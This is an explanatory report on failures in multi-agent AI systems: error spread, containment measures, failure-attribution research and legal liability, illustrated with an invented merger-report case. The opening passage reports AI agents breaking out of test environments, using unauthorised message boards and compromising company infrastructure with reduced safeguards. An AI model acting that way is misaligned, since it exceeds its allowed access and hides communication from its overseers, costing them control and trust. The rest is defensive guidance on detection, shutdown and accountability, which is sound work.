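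According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards and also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure. The incident had precursors. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of agents breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on them. In CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company describes the breach as a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as much as of security. OpenAI says that Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and had begun to contain it before the two companies' teams made contact.

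METR's account has limits. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 long transcripts, and they say these agents were often unreliable. The agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the report can't show which safeguard would have prevented the attack. The firm's situation is also very different, since nobody has asked its agents to break into anything. But the firm could make the same mistake of assuming that agents are isolated because it gave them no official way to communicate. It should check which resources its agents can all reach, such as a shared folder or an outside service, and log how they use them.

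### Stopping an error between agents

Xie and colleagues tested a program that sits between agents and checks each message before delivery. It splits the message into separate claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns it to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. It treats all other claims as uncertain. In its fast setting, the program labels uncertain claims and passes them on. In the balanced setting, it also verifies those from influential agents, such as an orchestrator, and in the strict setting it verifies them all.

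The researchers compared it with three other methods on one chain, one star and one group of peers. The table shows how often each method produced a usable result without the planted error, and the average cost of its successful runs.

| Method | Usable and free of the error | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own messages | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Claim checking, fast | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
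| Claim checking, balanced | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Claim checking, strict | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| CFG, which checks the route of the work | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |

AGrail kept the error out of the final result in 79% of runs, but usually left no usable result. A builder who measured only blocked errors would think it worked well. The strict setting used 87% more tokens than the balanced one and gained two percentage points, so strict checking makes sense only where an error would be very damaging.

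Blocking was essential. When the researchers let the program detect false claims but not hold them back, only 3.1% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2.2% without any protection, and the program still used nearly five times as many tokens. A warning does very little if other agents are free to ignore it, as in the software release where a "BLOCK" warning didn't stop anything.

The program has two weaknesses that matter for the merger report. It checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and nobody has one for a new merger. The firm would have to use the filings and official announcements instead, which takes longer and settles fewer questions. The program also slowed the errors more than it eliminated them. In one test on LangGraph, the fast setting cut the fitted *β* from 0.42 to 0.07 and the share of agents reached from 80% to 18%. But *βρ* was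 still above *δ*, so the error could have kept spreading in a longer job.

### Containment measures for the merger report

No single measure deals with all four failures. After the July incident, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* grouped the company's own plans under security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. A firm that only uses models can't do much about their alignment, but it can take most of the following steps:

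| Measure | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A time limit for each agent, regular saving of its work, and a replacement that can take over | A stopped agent | The replacement may repeat the step that caused the stop |
| Separate entries for "asked, no reply" and "nobody asked" | A stopped agent whose silence others take for a finding | An agent may fill in the wrong entry |
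| A compulsory comparison with the source before another agent may use a claim | A wrong result that others accept | The comparison can miss a later filing that nobody opened |
| A rule that only the orchestrator can change an assignment, and narrow permissions for every agent | A harmful instruction from a web page or a colleague | The orchestrator may pass on the instruction itself |
| No contact between agents unless the firm allows it, and an alert for any new channel | A harmful instruction that spreads outside the planned arrangement | Somebody has to respond to the alert |
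| A checker that uses a different model and finds its own sources | A flaw shared by all | Different models can still make the same mistake |

The orchestrator needs the most protection, since its failure affects every other agent. The firm should save the orchestrator's plan and the subagents' results outside the orchestrator's context window, so that a new orchestrator can continue if the first one stops. A person should approve the background that goes into every brief, because an error there would spread furthest. For three subagents, this background is perhaps a page of text.

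Once an error has spread, the work that relied on it has to be corrected along with the agent that made it. If each entry in the shared folder lists the entries it relies on, a short program can find everything that depends on the wrong lease date. The orchestrator can then withdraw those entries and have agents redo them, while keeping the rest. It should start new agents for this, because the old ones still have the wrong date in their context windows and may use it again.

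If agents are spreading a harmful instruction, the firm should stop them before it investigates. The shutdown control has to be outside the agents, and it has to revoke their credentials and cut off their shared storage as well as stop their programs. The firm should test it on a harmless job beforehand and make sure the traces survive the shutdown.

The firm can measure its system's weak points by planting errors. It could put a false lease date in the filings agent's answer on 20 old mergers and count how often the operations agent relies on it. If that happens 12 times, *β* for this link is about 60%, although with so few trials it could be from 39% to 78%. The firm can then plant the same error in the orchestrator's brief and compare how far it spreads. Repeating both tests after adding the source check would show whether the check stops the error or only adds a warning to it.

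## Tracing a failure and deciding who answers for it

Containment limits the damage an error does, but some errors will still reach a finished report. Suppose the merger report overstates the savings, and a client of the firm loses $2 million on an investment that relied on it. The traces contain these steps (the example is invented):

| Step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 | The data vendor's agent misreads a filing and reports that a warehouse lease ends in 2036. It ends in 2026. |
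| 17 | The filings agent copies the date into its table without opening the filing, although its brief told it to check every date. |
| 23 | The operations agent assumes ten more years of cheap rent and overestimates the savings. |
| 31 | The orchestrator puts the estimate in the report. |
| 32 | The analyst reads the summary and approves the report. |

Deciding whose fault a failure was involves three questions: which step caused it, which party could have prevented it, and who must answer for it and perhaps pay. Step 14 probably caused this failure, because everything that went wrong later depended on it. The vendor could have tested its agent on more filings, but the firm could have prevented the loss more cheaply, with a program that rejects any date nobody has compared with its source. The client hired the firm and has no contract with the vendor, so it will most likely claim against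 the firm. The firm can then try to recover the money from the vendor, if their contract allows it.

### What counts as the cause

Failure attribution deals with the first question. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave it the definition that most later work uses. Let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if a run *τ* fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take one mistaken action and replace it with a correct one. Leave the earlier steps alone, let the later steps adjust, and call the result *τ*′. The mistake is a decisive error if

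*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0.

A run can contain several decisive errors. The report would have been right if either the vendor's agent had read the filing correctly or the filings agent had opened it at step 17. In such cases Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the earliest error, which here is the vendor's agent's misreading of the filing.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If an agent had an explicit duty to check earlier work, the system could still recover until that agent missed the error, so that agent is responsible. The filings agent's brief included checking every date, so this rule assigns the failure to step 17.

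Both rules are reasonable, because a builder can use the earliest error to find where the false date came from and the missed check to find which safeguard failed. But under the first rule, the failure in this trace is attributed to the vendor's agent, and under the second, to the firm's own. Two companies that plan to settle disputes with an attribution tool must first agree on the definition.

A third approach, from *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), allows a failure to have several contributing steps, and has the model explain each one and propose a better action. For the merger report, that list would be more useful than either answer alone, because the firm wants to fix its own check whether or not it blames the vendor.

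### What a trace has to record

Chen and colleagues collected traces of 220 failed runs from two groups of agents and a single-agent programming system. Each trace contains the task, the system's design, and the agents' standing instructions and tools. For every step, it records which agent acted, everything the model received, what it wrote, and the raw exchanges with tools. A small program between the agents and the models captured all of this without changing the agents.

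Many logs contain only what the agents wrote. If the firm has only the vendor's answer, "lease ends 2036", it can't tell whether the agent misread the filing or correctly copied a filing that was wrong. Chen and colleagues tested how much such gaps matter by hiding parts of the traces from a model that could search through them:

| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
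| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No information on the system's set-up | 57% | 23% |
| No record of what each agent received | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

Missing inputs made failures hardest to trace, especially to the exact step. Letting the model rerun parts of the job to test whether a correction would have helped raised its accuracy at identifying the step from 30% to 33%. Reruns require keeping every old system in working order, which is a lot of effort for such a small gain, so a firm with a limited budget should store the inputs first.

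A record detailed enough for debugging may not be enough to decide who is accountable. For that, the firm also needs the identity and permission records described earlier, the version of each model, and a copy of what the analyst saw before approving the report. Without that copy, nobody can judge later whether the analyst could have noticed the error.

### How well models find the error

Zhang and colleagues also produced the best-known test of automatic attribution. Their data set, Who&When, has 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm built 126 of the systems, each for one question, and each contributes one run of at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hierarchy that Microsoft developed, and have up to 130 steps.

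Three experts spent 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure, labelling the responsible agent and step in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those through discussion, so the final labels are partly a matter of judgement.

The researchers then had GPT-4o search for the error in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake that looked decisive, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. The averages below cover short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

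| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the full log helped GPT-4o judge which agent was at fault, but with this method it did worse than chance at finding the faulty step. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

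The methods were more useful across many failures than on a single one. In the Magentic-One runs, each method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made the most decisive errors. A firm with 50 bad reports could therefore learn which agent to improve first, even if it couldn't trust the verdict on any one report.

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked several of them to find the error. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52% of the short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in 39% of the long ones. GPT-4o's best figures were 26% on short logs and 9% on long ones. But the new percentages appear to come from only 63 short and 28 long logs, so Opus's true rate on long logs could be anywhere from about 24% to 58%.

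A better search method also helps. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps drew on information from which earlier ones. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces their sources and effects, and picks the decisive one. In one failed run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another left one film out of a comparison at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. Because the table was correct, the method identified step 16 as the decisive one, as the human experts had.

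Using GLM-5.2, Deng and colleagues found the right agent in 72.3% of all 184 runs and the exact step in 52.7%. The best of seven rival methods found the exact step in 43.5% of runs with the same model. Deng and colleagues' result is the strongest on the full data set among the studies described here, but there may be better ones elsewhere.

Attribution can also take little compute. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final answer and follows handoffs and repeated figures backwards, so the model reads only the steps that contributed to the result. In each main test, it was slightly more accurate than the best of ten competing methods and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens than that method.

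### Planted errors are easier to find

Some published scores are far higher than these, but mostly on failures that researchers created deliberately. Who&When Pro, a later data set, contains 12,326 such failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers planted one error in each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. The resulting labels are much more reliable than expert opinion because the makers know which change caused each failure.

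The drawback is that planted errors can look different from natural ones. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that a simple word-counting program identified the planted error in every one of 311 runs of one system, even though it looked at each step separately. In almost all of these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error, a side effect of how the error was planted.

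Models trained on those runs scored nearly 100%, largely by learning where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error, the trained models lost 31 to 99 percentage points, while models without that training lost at most 9.

Two other studies make it possible to compare planted and natural errors. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks the steps of a run by their wording. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks at selected handoffs whether the receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one.

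| Method | Exact step, planted errors | Exact step, natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 90.9% | 27.1% |
| Guo and colleagues, Magentic-One runs only | 80.9% | 31.0% |
| Word counting, tested by Xu and Gao | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1, tested by Xu and Gao | 48.1% | 54.5% |

The natural failures also came from different tasks, and often from longer runs, so planting errors doesn't explain the whole gap. GPT-4.1, which wasn't trained on the labels, did no worse on natural errors than on planted ones. Still, a vendor who advertises 90% accuracy should say what kind of failure it tested on. A firm that buys such a tool can test it on its own past failures.

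A good tool probably finds the exact step in a quarter to half of real failures. Even in the best result above, the tool picks the wrong agent in more than a quarter of failures. This accuracy is good enough to show a builder where to look first, but it is a poor basis for deciding which company pays $2 million.

### Tools that help people read traces

Since people still have to make the final judgement, some researchers have tried to make traces easier to read. For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight developers, all of whom found it mentally demanding to get an overview from raw logs. Their tool summarises a run in three layers: the overall plan and how it changed, each action and its outcome, and the detailed log. An investigator could start with "estimate savings", see that this relied on the lease table, and open only the messages about leases.

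Twelve developers then diagnosed a faulty system with this tool and with a simplified version that showed only the detailed logs. With the full tool they identified more potential errors and reported a lower mental workload. These results are encouraging, but the study was small, and developers who identify more potential errors may still miss the decisive one. The study also compared the tool only with a simplified version of itself, not with the commercial software developers already use.

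The same system can also succeed on one run and fail on another with identical inputs. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this problem that lines up several runs of one task by what the agents had learned at each stage, even if they learned it in different ways. For the merger report, one stage might be "knows when each lease ends". If four runs found that a lease ends in 2026 and the fifth found 2036, the investigator can go straight to the steps that led to that stage in the fifth run.

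Yan and colleagues designed the tool with five developers over six months and evaluated it through one detailed case and expert interviews. The experts found it useful, but without a controlled comparison, nobody knows how much time it saves or whether it leads to more correct diagnoses. Repeated runs can't reconstruct the original failure if a website or database has changed since.

### How the arrangement affects the evidence

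Both tools are for systems with a central orchestrator. In a hierarchy, the orchestrator's log is a natural place to start because it contains every assignment and every answer. But the log can leave out what a subagent did or failed to do, so the investigator also needs the subagents' own traces.

Peer agents' records are spread across several logs, so an investigator has to merge them, put the messages in order, and work out which messages each agent had read before it acted. Hybrid systems require the same work for messages that agents send each other directly. Independent parallel agents are the easiest to investigate, because an error in one agent's text can only have come from that agent, its instructions or its sources.

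Voting can make it impossible to trace a failure to one agent, even with better logs. Suppose three peers vote on the savings, and all three independently choose the wrong figure. Correcting any one vote still leaves a two-to-one majority for it, so by the definition of Zhang and colleagues no single vote was decisive. If only two had chosen the wrong figure, correcting either vote would have changed the result, and choosing the earlier one is arbitrary. Responsibility in such a group is better placed on whoever chose the voting rule and the models.

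A little evidence suggests that it is harder to identify which agent caused a failure when the agents are peers. Guo and colleagues tested a method for finding planted errors in three kinds of system. It identified the right agent in 84.0% of failures in Magentic-One's hierarchy, 65.4% in a system whose agents work in sequence, and 59.2% in one whose agents debate. The tasks and scoring rules also differed between the systems, so the way the agents were organised may explain only part of the difference.

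Failures are hardest to trace when the delegation chain is long and its agents belong to several owners. The firm can record what it sent to the vendor's agent and what came back, but the misreading happened on the vendor's computers. If the vendor's agent had passed the work to a third company, the vendor might not have the relevant log either. Each company could have an accurate record of receiving a task from one side and an answer from the other, but those records would not show whether the analyst, who authorised a search for lease data, had also authorised the third company to do it.

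### Liability firebreaks

Tomašev and colleagues propose limiting this problem with "liability firebreaks", which are fixed points in a delegation chain. An agent that reaches one must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, without the right to pass it on, or stop and ask a person for new authority.

In practice, the agent's owner has to accept the liability. Suppose the firm's contract puts a firebreak at the vendor. The vendor's agent may then hire any other agent, but if the lease date is wrong, the vendor answers for it. The main attraction of this arrangement is that the firm doesn't have to prove which agent made the mistake, since attribution often fails.

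This protection can be expensive. If a lease table has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $2 million loss, the expected loss is $20. A vendor that charges $2.50 for the table can't accept that liability without raising its price several times over. It will probably insist on capping its liability, perhaps at $10,000, leaving the firm to bear or insure the rest. Stopping to ask a person instead costs less but adds to the approval requests that already tire reviewers. Nobody seems to have tested firebreaks in working systems.

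A firebreak can also put the blame in the wrong place. If the chain stops for the analyst's approval, the analyst may become the person who officially accepted the risk. But if the report contains 200 figures and the analyst has ten minutes to check them, that leaves three seconds per figure, and the analyst has no real chance of catching the error. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this a moral crumple zone. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect its passengers, the nearest person takes the blame and protects the system and the company behind it. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people could serve this purpose in delegation chains.

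Human approval can still be used despite this objection, but the analyst should answer for an approval only if the request showed the relevant evidence, there was enough time to read it, and refusing was a realistic option. If the firm set the ten-minute limit, the firm should answer for what the analyst missed because of that limit.

### What present law covers

The legal texts discussed here place duties on people and companies, and none treats an AI agent as a party that can owe money. Saying that an agent caused the harm therefore explains, at most, how it happened.

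California's civil code now bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from defending itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule comes from AB 316, in force since January 2026. If the client sued in California, neither the firm nor the vendor could use that defence. The law doesn't make them automatically liable, because they can still argue that the error didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was partly at fault. It has no rule for dividing the blame when one company's agent delegates work to another's, so a court would have to rely on ordinary principles of fault and whatever traces the companies kept.

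The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation more directly. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the person can claim the full amount from any of them. A court can also order a company to disclose evidence. If the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective, so a company that can't produce its traces may be in a worse position than one whose traces show that it made mistakes.

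The directive wouldn't help the client in the merger example, because it covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not a purely financial loss. It would matter if, for instance, agents that managed a home's heating caused a fire. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component if it integrated the component or agreed to its integration, but it is unclear from the text whether a manufacturer that lets an agent choose its own helpers has agreed in advance to all of them.

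The EU AI Act mainly sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong. A provider develops an AI system, or has another company develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. The strictest duties, which do not apply yet, concern high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. Providers of these systems will have to build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. They will also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which partly answers the crumple-zone objection.

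A merger report for investors is probably not high-risk, so most of this wouldn't bind the firm. If the same agents judged loan applicants, most of it would, and the Act's categories would be hard to apply. The firm is clearly the deployer of its own orchestrator. But if the vendor's agent brings in a third company's agent for two minutes, the Act doesn't specify whether the firm is also using that agent "under its authority". The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the suppliers of its parts. This works when people choose the suppliers beforehand, but much less well when an agent chooses one mid-task. The duty to keep logs has a similar gap because the firm doesn't control the third company's logs.

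Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by its Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, is the only one of the four texts written specifically for agents. It advises organisations to limit what agents can do, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout an agent's life, and give users enough information to act responsibly. It also recommends dividing responsibilities clearly, both within an organisation and between the organisation and its suppliers. The framework is voluntary. It can help a firm decide what to put in a contract, but it doesn't determine who pays for a failure if an agent delegates to another company's agent and the contract doesn't cover that delegation.

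Who answers for the client's $2 million would therefore depend mostly on contracts and on the ordinary law of negligence, which varies from country to country. The firm has the most influence over its contract with the vendor. That contract should state whether the vendor's agent may delegate further, and make the vendor answerable, up to an agreed amount, for any agent it brings in. It should require the vendor to keep the inputs and outputs of every step and hand them over if there is a dispute. It should also settle whether a failure counts against the party that made the error or the party that agreed to check for it, since that clause alone could decide which company bears the loss in the merger example.
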